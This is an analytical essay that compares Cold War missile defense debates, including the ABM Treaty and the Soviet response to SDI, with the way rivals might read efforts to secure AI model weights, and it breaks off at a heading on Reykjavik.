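# Missile defense and the protection of AI model weights as defensive measures read as bids for dominance

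## Why a defensive measure can look like preparation for attack

Missile defense uses radars and interceptors to destroy ballistic missiles before they reach their targets. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over it from the 1960s on, and the United States still argues over it with Russia and China. The main strategic objection to a shield over a whole country is that it might let that country attack first and survive the retaliation.

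Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) store each trained model as a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model, so the companies have reason to protect it. A rival country could find that protection as alarming as a missile shield, even though securing a file looks harmless. If nobody can copy a country's best models, that country may stay ahead for longer and do more with its advantage while it lasts. Nuclear strategists studied the general form of this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

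### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, the expected loss comes from retaliation. Neither superpower could reliably stop the other's missiles, but each could respond to an attack by destroying the other's cities.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the American research organization RAND, disputed the common belief that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. He argued that deterrence depended on whether a state could still retaliate after the worst attack the other side could make. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The weapons the victim could still fire afterwards are its retaliatory force, and the threat to an attacker depends on that force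 rather than on the size of the peacetime arsenal.

Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the Americans scattered the bombers over ten sites, in extraordinarily strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it was about one in a million. Any bomber already in the air, armed and ready, would have to get past an alert air defense.

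On this account, a retaliatory force must do six things. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's active defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A rival can stop it at any of these steps. A first strike threatens its survival, and a missile shield threatens its ability to get through. The combination is worse than either alone because the shield then faces only the missiles that the strike missed. Interceptors that would be hopeless against a full attack might cope with the smaller number that remain.

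In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, with each side's population as the hostages. He concluded that weapons that can only hurt civilians may be safer than weapons that can destroy the enemy's missiles, because they give neither side an incentive to shoot first. By the same reasoning, a country that shields its cities frees its own population while still holding the other side's hostage.

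### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Strategists call a nuclear relationship stable when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) and neither side feels pushed to build more weapons by what the other builds (arms race stability). Governments use the word "stability" far more loosely, as James Acton complained in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), but PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still adopts the narrow two-part definition as a baseline.

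Fear alone can make a crisis unstable. A government that does not want war may still attack if it thinks it is about to be attacked. Its rival knows this and so has more reason to attack, which the first government also knows. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether small suspicions between two perfectly rational players could compound in this way until they went to war.

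The same fear also drives arms races, but more slowly. Acton sorts a worried state's responses by how long they take. The state can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev moved existing weapons when he put missiles in Cuba. In early 1962 he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and Acton counts this among the causes of his decision.

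Although the fear is the same, the two terms are worth keeping because a defense can help with one kind of stability and harm the other. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, treated them as separate tests and noted the conflict. A shield of uncertain quality makes an aggressor less willing to risk a first strike, which is good in a crisis. The same uncertainty gives both sides a reason to buy more missiles, interceptors and countermeasures until they feel sure of the outcome again.

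The study also described a case in which each side's defenses can limit the damage from weakened retaliation but not from a full attack. Each side might then see striking first as its only chance of survival. The Office expected that as the two countries began to build defenses without an agreement, each would suspect the other of planning a first strike and would add offensive and defensive weapons in response. Those additions would look to the other side like preparations for a first strike.

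### Jervis and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows and alarm nobody except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also cut off another country's trade and seize its colonies. British intentions mattered little, because even a rival that trusted the current government in London had to allow for the next one.

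Jervis asks when the dilemma is severe and when it nearly disappears, and the answer turns on two variables.

One factor is whether defense or offense has the advantage, which involves two questions. The first, which mostly governs arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive spending to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack. If defense is cheap, a state can restore its position with a smaller effort than the one that disturbed it, the next reaction is smaller still, and the race dies down. The second question, which governs crises, is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces both sides already have.

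The other variable is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Jervis gives this more weight because a clear distinction nearly eliminates the security dilemma, while an advantage for the defense only eases it. When the distinction is clear, a state can arm itself without threatening others, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. Together, the two variables produce four possible situations.

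| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offense and defense look alike | The worst case: arms races are likely, and crises reward whoever strikes first | A dilemma remains, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| Offense and defense look different | No dilemma, though aggression can still pay; purchases give warning of it | The safest case |

Many people have doubted that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis grants that the distinction is not sharp but thinks some cases are clear. A fixed fortress, for example, is defensive because it cannot be moved into another country's territory.

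Fortresses have worried people, with reason. Jervis repeats a remark that Winston Churchill attributed to the German foreign minister in 1936: once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany, and would change their foreign policies accordingly. The fortifications threatened no one directly, but they freed Germany to act in the east. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, and Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one. The promise helped Japan because unprotected bases made an American attack harder. But the United States refused to discuss the defenses of Hawaii, on the ground that they posed no threat to Japan, so whether a fortification was threatening could depend on which island it was on. Jervis argues more generally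 that when a state is both stronger than its neighbors and invulnerable, its safety lets it exploit them.

Nuclear weapons produce what Jervis calls a reversal of common sense. If peace depends on mutual vulnerability, the dangerous weapons are the ones that protect people. An area defense, meaning a missile defense that covers cities or a whole territory, would shield its owner's population from retaliation and let the owner try to change the status quo. A point defense covers something small, such as a missile silo, and preserves little besides the ability to retaliate. Jervis classes thicker concrete around silos as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier. He also notes that some arms controllers judged defenses by what they protected, opposing them for cities while favoring them for missile fields.

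A defensive measure can look like preparation for attack even when it is small and nobody has bad intentions. Li (2016), in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK*, describes one radar in South Korea as a textbook case in which neither Seoul nor Beijing meant to threaten the other.

The idea has limits, though. In *Fear Factor*, Charles Glaser (2024) distinguishes insecure states from greedy ones. An insecure state arms because it is afraid, so reassurance may calm it. The usual prescription for a greedy state, which wants what others have, is deterrence. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and a protest against another state's defenses is poor evidence either way, because both kinds of state would protest.

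Acton also reports an older objection, that wars are not mainly caused by one side wrongly believing that the other is about to attack. Wohlstetter was among those who made it, in 1988. Acton concedes that politics drives conflict but makes the narrower claim that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pressure to fire first out of fear. That is reason enough to worry about a shield, but it does not show that a shield would cause a war.

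### What there is to steal from an AI company

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are long sequences of calculations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are the model weights. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

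Developing a model's weights takes data, research and long runs on large numbers of chips, all of which a thief avoids by copying them. The copy works as well as the original on any suitable chips, and the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft. This is why RAND calls the weights a developer's crown jewels. When the RAND report was new, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote it, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that future models were the greater worry. Nevo thought it plausible that within two years models would matter a great deal to national security, for instance because someone might misuse them to develop a biological weapon.

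Besides weights, a rival might want algorithmic insights, which are the methods and know-how that go into building AI models, such as how to select the data, how to arrange the network, and which promising ideas turn out to fail. Weights fill a very large file, so a company can at least hope to monitor the routes by which they might leave. An insight may be short enough to share in a conversation, and employees take insights with them when they change jobs. Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, which becomes outdated as the owner trains the next, while stolen insights help the rival train a next model of its own if it has the chips.

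A company's lead, meaning the number of months by which its best models are ahead of a rival's, could shrink even if its weights were perfectly secure. The rival might, for example, train its own model on the protected model's answers, a technique called distillation that doesn't require access to the weights.

### The comparison as four claims

The comparison between protecting model weights and building a missile shield depends on four claims. If any of them is false, the history of missile defense would be a poor guide to how a rival will interpret efforts to secure the weights, whether or not those efforts are wise.

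1. The measure works well enough to matter. A shield has to stop a meaningful part of a weakened reply. Weight security has to keep out a capable state's spies for long enough to change who is ahead, and by how much. Expectations count here as well as performance: Acton observes that fears about missile defense can feed anxiety in a crisis whether or not they are technically justified.

2. It removes something the rival relies on. Against a shield, that is the power to retaliate. Against locked weights it might be the chance to catch up by copying, or a broader confidence that nobody can stay far in front for long. A government that expects to catch up through its own research loses much less.

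3. The rival notices, and reads the measure as hostile. What its planners do is better evidence than what its diplomats say, for the reason that Glaser's distinction suggests.

4. The rival's answer leaves both worse off. A shield that provokes more new missiles than it can stop has bought its owner nothing. In AI the equivalent might be a faster and more careless race, or sabotage. It might also be nothing worse than better locks on the other side.

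Jervis's examples suggest opposite answers for model weights. The closest everyday comparison to securing weights is putting bars on a window, which only a burglar has reason to resent. Thickening the concrete around a missile silo is almost as harmless. But the German fortifications of 1936 were also concrete, and they were a problem because of what Germany could do once they were built. Whether the Chinese government sees an American company's protection of its weights as more like the window bars or the fortifications depends on how much the models can do, and on what it thinks the US government would do with a lead that nobody could copy.

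## The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their territory against each other's missiles. The agreement was based on the idea that a country could endanger itself by protecting its cities. Many people found this idea perverse, including at least one of the men who later negotiated the treaty. American officials came to accept it before Soviet officials did, partly because they had seen how their own government reacted to Soviet missile defenses.

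### The shield around Moscow

The Soviet Union shot down a ballistic missile in a test in 1961 and then built a defense around Moscow, with interceptors that the Americans called Galosh. Soviet leaders saw nothing provocative in this. The diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense* (2023) that their position was "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil."

In December 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara described the Soviet missile defense system to President Lyndon Johnson in a draft memorandum, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1966). The Soviets were building six complexes with 16 launchers each. American intelligence expected them to do well against a small attack by the missiles of the day and to fail against a very heavy one. A second system, which the intelligence agencies called Tallinn, stretched across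 the northwestern approaches to the Soviet Union. The agencies disagreed about whether it was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both.

The only Soviet missile defense McNamara was sure of was around Moscow, but he wanted American forces to be ready for one around the other major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. The United States had already spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other devices to help its missiles get through. It was also preparing to put several warheads on each of its newer missiles, each aimed at a different target. Under McNamara's plans, American missile warheads would increase from 1,566 in 1967 to 6,931 in 1976. He presented the multiple warheads as a hedge against several Soviet developments, but the National Academies, in *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, attribute them largely to the Moscow system.

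McNamara believed that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to deter an American attack, and he thought its interceptors were far inferior to the American design. He still wanted enough warheads to overwhelm a much larger defense than the one he could see. This policy is better evidence of how a defense looks to the other side than a diplomatic protest would be, because it cost a great deal of money and he explained it in a secret memorandum.

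### McNamara's case against an American shield

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, also wanted a shield. An earlier design, Nike-Zeus, had slow interceptors and radars that turned mechanically, so a large attack would have overwhelmed it. Its successor, Nike-X, used radars that steered their beams electronically, and it had two kinds of interceptor. One would destroy warheads above the atmosphere at ranges of over 400 nautical miles, so about a dozen batteries could give some cover to the whole country. The other, Sprint, would attack warheads after the air had separated them from the lighter decoys. Together they would provide an area defense, with extra protection for the largest cities.

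McNamara advised Johnson not to build a missile defense. He argued that American security rested on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy the Soviet Union as a major power. He thought killing a fifth to a third of its people and wrecking half to two-thirds of its industry would be enough. He assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the same power over the United States and that, if an American missile defense took it away, they would build more weapons until they regained it.

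The memorandum estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976, in millions:

| | Soviets strike first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No American shield | 100 | 80 |
| Light shield, with extra cover for 25 cities | 15 | 15 |
| Heavy shield, with extra cover for 50 cities | 10 | 5 |
| Light shield, after 200 more Soviet mobile missiles | 90 | 75 |
| Heavy shield, after 650 more Soviet mobile missiles | 75 | 70 |

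Either shield would save tens of millions of lives if the Soviets did not respond, which McNamara called a most unrealistic assumption. Soviet planners had to deter an American first strike. They would respond to a heavy shield because it would cut American deaths from Soviet retaliation to 5 million.

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, countered that some protection was better than none and that a full shield might save 50 to 80 million Americans, according to Time's *The ABM* (1969). In McNamara's table, the heavy shield would save 25 million people in a Soviet first strike even after the Soviets had responded to the shield. McNamara did not consider this a meaningful reduction because 75 million would still die.

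Jervis's test is whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset a dollar spent by the other side. Here the result depended on how many Americans the Soviets needed to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, one dollar of mobile missiles would offset four dollars of American defense. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to outspend the Americans by five to three. Adding warheads to their existing large missiles would be far cheaper than building mobile ones. McNamara also doubted the American cost estimate. The listed price of the heavy shield was $17.6 billion, but he expected any defense against the Soviet Union, once begun, to cost about $40 billion over ten years, because residents of places like Tampa and Sacramento would demand the protection that New York had.

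This argument was mostly about arms race stability, since both countries would spend more and neither would be safer. The table shows less about crisis stability. Without a shield, an American first strike would lower American deaths only from 100 million to 80 million, because so many Soviet weapons would survive it. The danger in a crisis is easier to see when the first strike is more effective.

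### The arithmetic of a leaky shield

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one has a shield that can stop 100. If the other country attacks with everything it has, the shield stops a tenth of the warheads and 900 arrive. But if the shielded country strikes first and leaves its rival only 120 warheads to retaliate with, the shield stops five-sixths of them and 20 arrive. The shield is therefore worth most to the side that strikes first.

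The shield stops 100 warheads in both cases, but stopping them matters more in the second because damage does not rise in proportion to the number of explosions. The first hundred warheads to land can destroy the largest cities, while the nine-hundredth falls on a country already in ruins. A reckless government might think it could survive 20. Its rival knows this, so in a crisis the rival has a new reason to fire its missiles before they are destroyed.

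The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the shield stops warheads until it runs out of interceptors, rather than stopping a fixed share of them. A shield that stopped one warhead in ten would let through 108 of the 120 surviving warheads and give its owner little reason to attack. The second is that the first strike destroys 880 of 1,000 warheads, which is very hard if many of them are on submarines at sea. Formal models of stability handle both complications more carefully, but the simple version shaped the debate.

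With the same numbers, a small shield can set off a large buildup. To land 120 warheads again, the rival needs 220 to survive the first strike. If only 12 percent survive, as before, it must build more than 800 new warheads to offset 100 interceptors. Or it could protect its existing warheads well enough that 22 percent survive. A point defense around its missile silos might achieve this without shielding cities, which is why the difference between area and point defenses became so important to the treaty's critics.

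At least one senior American official valued missile defense for the same reason the Soviets had to fear it. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote in a memorandum to President Richard Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president would be as resolute in a crisis if the Soviets could retaliate more heavily. The National Security Archive, a private group that publishes declassified documents, released the memorandum in 2001. It does not show that anyone planned a first strike.

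### Glassboro, June 1967

American officials began suggesting a mutual ban on missile defenses in January 1964. In Moscow, Timerbaev kept a file of their suggestions, and in late 1965 or early 1966 the foreign ministry asked the Soviet leadership to have the question examined. Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist and one of the main ideologists of the Soviet program, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defense. The Soviet government nevertheless told its ambassador in Washington in March 1966 to explore limits on defenses, if offensive weapons were limited too. The American arms control director was unenthusiastic about linking the two.

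Johnson then held back the money for Nike-X while he tried to arrange talks, and in June 1967 he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967) summarizes the exchanges. On the morning of June 23, Kosygin said that the root of the trouble was the growth of offensive weapons. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans would consider the entire arms race. He also complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem, and that afternoon he was still upset about a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he again objected that the Americans seemed to want talks about defensive systems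 only, which Johnson denied. Kosygin added that he saw little chance of progress while the war in Vietnam continued.

The Soviet foreign ministry had taken the question of how offense and defense interacted to the leadership more than a year before the meeting, and British ministers had raised it with Kosygin in London in February. In a common account of the meeting, however, the Soviets had never heard the theory. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes them as baffled and suggests that Kosygin knew little about the subject because Soviet generals kept nuclear doctrine to themselves. That may be partly right.

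His objection also made strategic sense. By McNamara's figures, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in 1967 and the Soviet Union had fewer than 500. A ban on defenses alone would have left the Soviets with fewer missiles and no defense against the American ones. An American diplomat in Moscow evidently understood the Soviet suspicion. In a letter of August 1967, published by the National Security Archive, he reported telling the Soviet ambassador that Washington was not trying to "freeze an advantage".

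### Sentinel and Safeguard

Johnson could not get the Soviets to negotiate, and Congress was pressing him to match the missile defense system around Moscow. On September 18, 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin system called Sentinel to protect the country against an accidental launch or a small attack by China. Most of his speech, which the Pentagon issued as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), nevertheless warned against building missile defenses. He said a heavy system would push the Soviets to increase their offensive forces until they had canceled it out, a pattern he called the "action-reaction phenomenon".

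Morton Halperin, of the Brookings Institution, considered this speech the most puzzling event in the affair. Its stated reason was weak by McNamara's own standards. Nine months earlier he had told Johnson that a decision about China could wait, because the United States could build a defense faster than China could build a significant missile force. The National Academies attributed the change to pressure from Congress, and an election year was approaching.

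Sentinel soon met public opposition because people did not want nuclear-armed interceptors outside their cities. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same radars and interceptors but was mainly meant to protect missile silos and bomber bases. Officially, the United States had switched from area defense to point defense, but the equipment was poorly suited to the new job. Many scientists pointed out that the system depended on a few large radars, which were much easier to destroy than the silos. The Senate approved the first phase by a single vote, cast by the vice president.

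The government's own papers undercut the case for Safeguard more than its critics did. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger's staff estimated in January 1971 that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defense. That August, Kissinger admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites. He kept asking for them because the administration had already requested the money and because they put pressure on the Soviets. Nixon hoped that Moscow would worry about Safeguard growing into an area defense, which made it hard for Soviet analysts to treat the system as harmless.

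### What the treaty allowed and prohibited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969. Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that both delegations arrived wanting to discuss offensive weapons but came to see missile defenses as the main problem. In late 1971 Shchukin, a Soviet delegate who had once lectured Timerbaev on the absurdity of forbidding defense, presented a Soviet proposal that the agreement expressly rule out a nationwide defense.

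Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, took the proposal as evidence that Moscow had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. His delegation had also noticed that the Soviets might instead be offering a broad promise to avoid specific limits on radars and future technology. The Americans accepted the promise but kept pressing for the limits. Negotiators from both sides worked out most of the remaining numbers in April 1972, on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland.

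Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on May 26, 1972. The State Department (1972) explained it article by article two weeks later. Most of the treaty's clauses prevent ways of evading its main ban.

| Term | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| No defense of the whole territory, and no "base" for one | Building a national network of radars first and adding the interceptors later |
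| Two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, at least 1,300 kilometers apart | Joining the sites into a defense of a whole region |
| 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site | A shield thick enough to stop a large retaliation |
| No systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles | Defenses that could cover areas far from the two sites |
| No rapid reloading, and no launchers that fire several interceptors at once | Making 100 launchers do the work of several hundred |
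| No giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, and no testing them for it | A national missile defense disguised as an air defense |
| New early-warning radars only on the borders, facing outward | Using those radars to guide interceptors over the interior |
| No interference with the other side's satellites, and no deliberate concealment | Cheating without detection |

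*Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains the 1,300-kilometer figure. The clause on anti-aircraft missiles addressed the problem that had arisen over Tallinn in 1966. The Soviet Union had thousands of these missiles, and the Americans would again have to plan for the worst if they could not tell what the missiles were for.

The treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, while even the light version of Nike-X would have had 2,300. A protocol in 1974 reduced each side to one site with 100. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, where they had 64 interceptors, and the Americans kept theirs at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Americans had shut down the Grand Forks site by 1975 because it had little military value by itself. Either country could leave the treaty with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened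 its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

### Why both governments signed

The treaty's preamble states McNamara's theory almost exactly, and Kissinger defended the treaty to Congress on the same grounds in June 1972. Three years earlier, he had advised Nixon against a ban. The declassified record suggests that other considerations mattered at least as much as the theory.

Congress was the most important of these. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office concede that the full Safeguard system could not pass "under any circumstances" and that even a four-site version had support mainly as a bargaining chip. The Americans therefore traded away something they were unlikely to get. In return, they stopped a Soviet program that might have kept growing and, in a separate agreement, obtained a five-year freeze on the number of Soviet intercontinental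 missiles. The notes treat it as an advantage that the deal did not limit the American multiple-warhead program.

The Soviets may not have given up much either. The Central Intelligence Agency reported in August 1970 that they had scaled back their plans for Moscow, probably because they recognized that a determined attack would defeat the system. Cost was another reason to cut back. At Glassboro, Kosygin had told Johnson how hard it was to refuse all the people who wanted money for peaceful projects.

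So the two countries gave up missile defenses that neither expected to work well against the other. That makes the treaty weaker evidence for the theory, though it doesn't make the theory false. It also makes the treaty a doubtful model for any agreement, on AI or anything else, that would require each side to give up something that works.

### Whether the treaty made things worse

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Failure of the ABM Treaty* argues against the treaty on the grounds that if defenses drive offensive buildups, limiting defenses should have let both arsenals level off, but they expanded enormously after 1972. From about 1974, missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. The Institute sees some sense in limiting area defenses, but the treaty also restricted point defenses, so Soviet planners could multiply these more accurate missiles knowing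 that almost nothing would shoot at them.

Silos are also easier to defend than cities. The defender covers only a small area, can wait until the warhead is close, and can accept the loss of some silos, whereas a single failure over a city is a catastrophe. But 100 interceptors at one site could not protect a force of 1,000 missiles. *SALT Implications of BMD Options*, a paper written around 1980, found that such a deployment would have virtually no military value to the United States. It estimated that American spending on developing missile defense systems had fallen to an eighth of its late-1960s level while the Soviet effort grew steadily, but acknowledged that the Soviet figures were very uncertain.

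Supporters of the treaty could answer that it gave up very little silo defense in 1972, because none worth having existed. Kissinger's office described a purpose-built system as "only a concept" that was years away, and the treaty allowed research on it to continue. It was also hard to permit point defenses while banning area defenses. The 1980 paper warned that the newer Soviet interceptors covered a fairly large area. Under looser rules, the Soviets might legally have defended much of their country while the Americans defended only silos. As a partial remedy, the paper suggested allowing the extra sites only where there were no cities or industry nearby.

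In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara said that limits on offensive weapons could not have lasted without limits on defenses, because a country facing growing missile defenses must add missiles or lose its deterrent. On this view, the buildup of the 1970s would have been worse without the treaty. Nobody can test that claim, but the timing partly supports it. The United States had planned most of its expansion by 1966, so the treaty cannot have caused that part.

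The timing is also a problem for McNamara's argument. The United States developed multiple warheads largely to get through Soviet missile defenses. The treaty then limited those defenses to 100 interceptors, and the Americans deployed the warheads anyway. A country that has already paid for its response to a defense may keep that response even if the defense is removed.

The critics are right that the treaty failed to stop the offensive buildup and that it restricted a kind of defense that could have made both sides safer. Their stronger claim, that the treaty was a major cause of the Soviet buildup, is true only if the Soviets would have built fewer missiles had American silos been better defended, but they might equally have built more to get through. The Foreign Policy Research Institute itself attributes the urge to build mainly to politics, and notes that the competition had virtually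 ceased by 2001, when the Cold War was over and the treaty was still in force.

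## The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

The 1972 treaty banned any missile defense of a whole country. It was still in force on March 23, 1983, when President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to work toward such a defense (*Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1983). He wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil, so that the country's safety would no longer rest on the threat of retaliation. He expected the work to take decades and promised to stay within the treaty, which allowed research. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and most people called it Star Wars because many of its weapons would be in space.

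Reagan anticipated the main objection, acknowledging that defenses combined with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", but in the same speech he called for modernizing American offensive forces.

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, objected within four days in an interview with the newspaper Pravda. The American ambassador, Arthur Hartman, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that it was the sharpest language from a top Soviet leader for some time. Andropov charged that the United States wanted to be able to carry out a first strike and leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. He added that the 1972 negotiators had inseparably linked offensive and defensive weapons. American officials had pressed that theory on a skeptical Kosygin in 1967.

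### Why the charge was plausible

American intelligence analysts reasoned about Soviet defenses in the same way. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an estimate from this period in which they judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defenses against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation. Soviet analysts had as much reason to think this way about an imperfect American defense.

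Soviet planners considered the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) alongside the other weapons the United States was building. The United States had been modernizing its strategic forces since the late 1970s, and Soviet planners thought it aimed to destroy more of their weapons on the ground. In late 1983 it began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, where they could reach Soviet targets very quickly. The Soviets feared that these missiles would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, described them as "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but Soviet leaders never believed them. To those leaders, it looked as though the United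 States could strike first with the new missiles and use SDI to stop any Soviet missiles that survived.

Soviet officials also feared that SDI's weapons could strike targets on the ground, a concern American officials were slower to notice. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, points out that Soviet officials disliked the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military had coined to include devices that could hit the ground. SDI's researchers were studying lasers and particle beams. An orbiting 25-megawatt laser that could deliver a kilojoule to each square centimeter of a rising missile might deliver about as much to a city, far more than enough to start fires or kill people. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon that could carry out a first strike almost instantly.

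The fear that a missile defense laser could also attack cities differed from the worry about retaliation. The interceptors of the 1960s could not attack a Soviet city, so the danger was what they might let the United States do with its other weapons. If the same laser can burn both missiles and cities, offense and defense look alike, which Jervis considered the more serious of the two conditions behind the security dilemma.

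American experts disagreed about whether the fear was realistic. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, two analysts with close ties to the nuclear establishment, calculated that a Soviet laser system good enough for missile defense could burn American cities, taking minutes for each. In March 1986 physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee told the State Department that lasers were inefficient at starting fires and useless against missile silos, though dangerous to parked aircraft and to people's eyesight. Since nuclear missiles were far more effective, the physicists thought the United States could credibly say that it had no offensive purpose. Gorbachev had already rejected that kind of assurance in his letter, arguing that each side must judge a weapon by what it can do.

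Westwick thinks this fear helps explain why Soviet leaders reacted so strongly to a shield their own scientists expected to defeat. The fear was also useful propaganda, but Gorbachev was still raising it with Reagan in May 1988, more than a year after he had agreed to negotiate about missiles in Europe without first getting limits on SDI.

### The plan to build a Soviet version

The best source on what Soviet officials did about SDI in private is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig used them to reconstruct the Soviet programs and found little sign of alarm in 1983. The commission that supervised the defense industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, none of them on anything connected with SDI. The Soviet Union had already tried to build lasers for missile defense but gave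 up in 1978 because they did not perform well enough. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The Soviet defense industry asked for its own version of the Strategic Defense Initiative. On July 15, 1985, the government approved two very large research programs to have the technology ready by 1995 in case it decided to build a multilayered missile defense. It did not commit to deploying anything.

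The first program, D-20, covered ground-based defenses. Its main project was the A-135, a new system for Moscow whose successors would protect other centers. D-20 also included point defenses for missile silos. One of these, Sambo, would apparently have used metal rods to destroy warheads just above the silo.

The second, SK-1000, covered space. It included research on shooting down missiles from orbit and several weapons for attacking satellites, among them lasers, interceptors and mines. It also paid for studies of weapons that could strike the ground from space, the kind of weapon Gorbachev had complained about to Reagan a month earlier.

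Much of this work predated SDI. Work on Skif, a satellite that would carry a laser, had begun in 1976. The government had first approved the new Moscow system in 1978, and one of the point defenses grew out of a project from the early 1960s. SK-1000 included the Soviet space shuttle, the Mir space station and nearly all the country's other satellites and launchers. Podvig thinks the ministries probably bundled these with the anti-SDI projects to secure their funding. Another supposed response, a fighter-launched anti-satellite rocket called Kontakt, copied an American weapon that was not part of SDI. The Soviet government approved Kontakt two weeks after that weapon's second test.

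Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, had long wondered how a program with so few results could have frightened anyone. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he quotes a researcher at a Soviet institute for the study of America who remembered that zealots in the industry "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds".

The size of the 1985 Soviet programs is, by itself, poor evidence of how threatened anyone felt. The Soviet ministries already had their projects, and SDI gave them a better argument for funding. McNamara, by contrast, ordered extra warheads because he feared what Soviet interceptors might become. The Soviet case complicates the rule that what a government's planners do is better evidence than what its diplomats say. Podvig finds that political and military leaders who worried about an arms race in defenses had no alternative to offer that summer.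 The United States was also considering whether to abandon the existing limits on offensive missiles, which made arms control look like a failing alternative.

### Reykjavik

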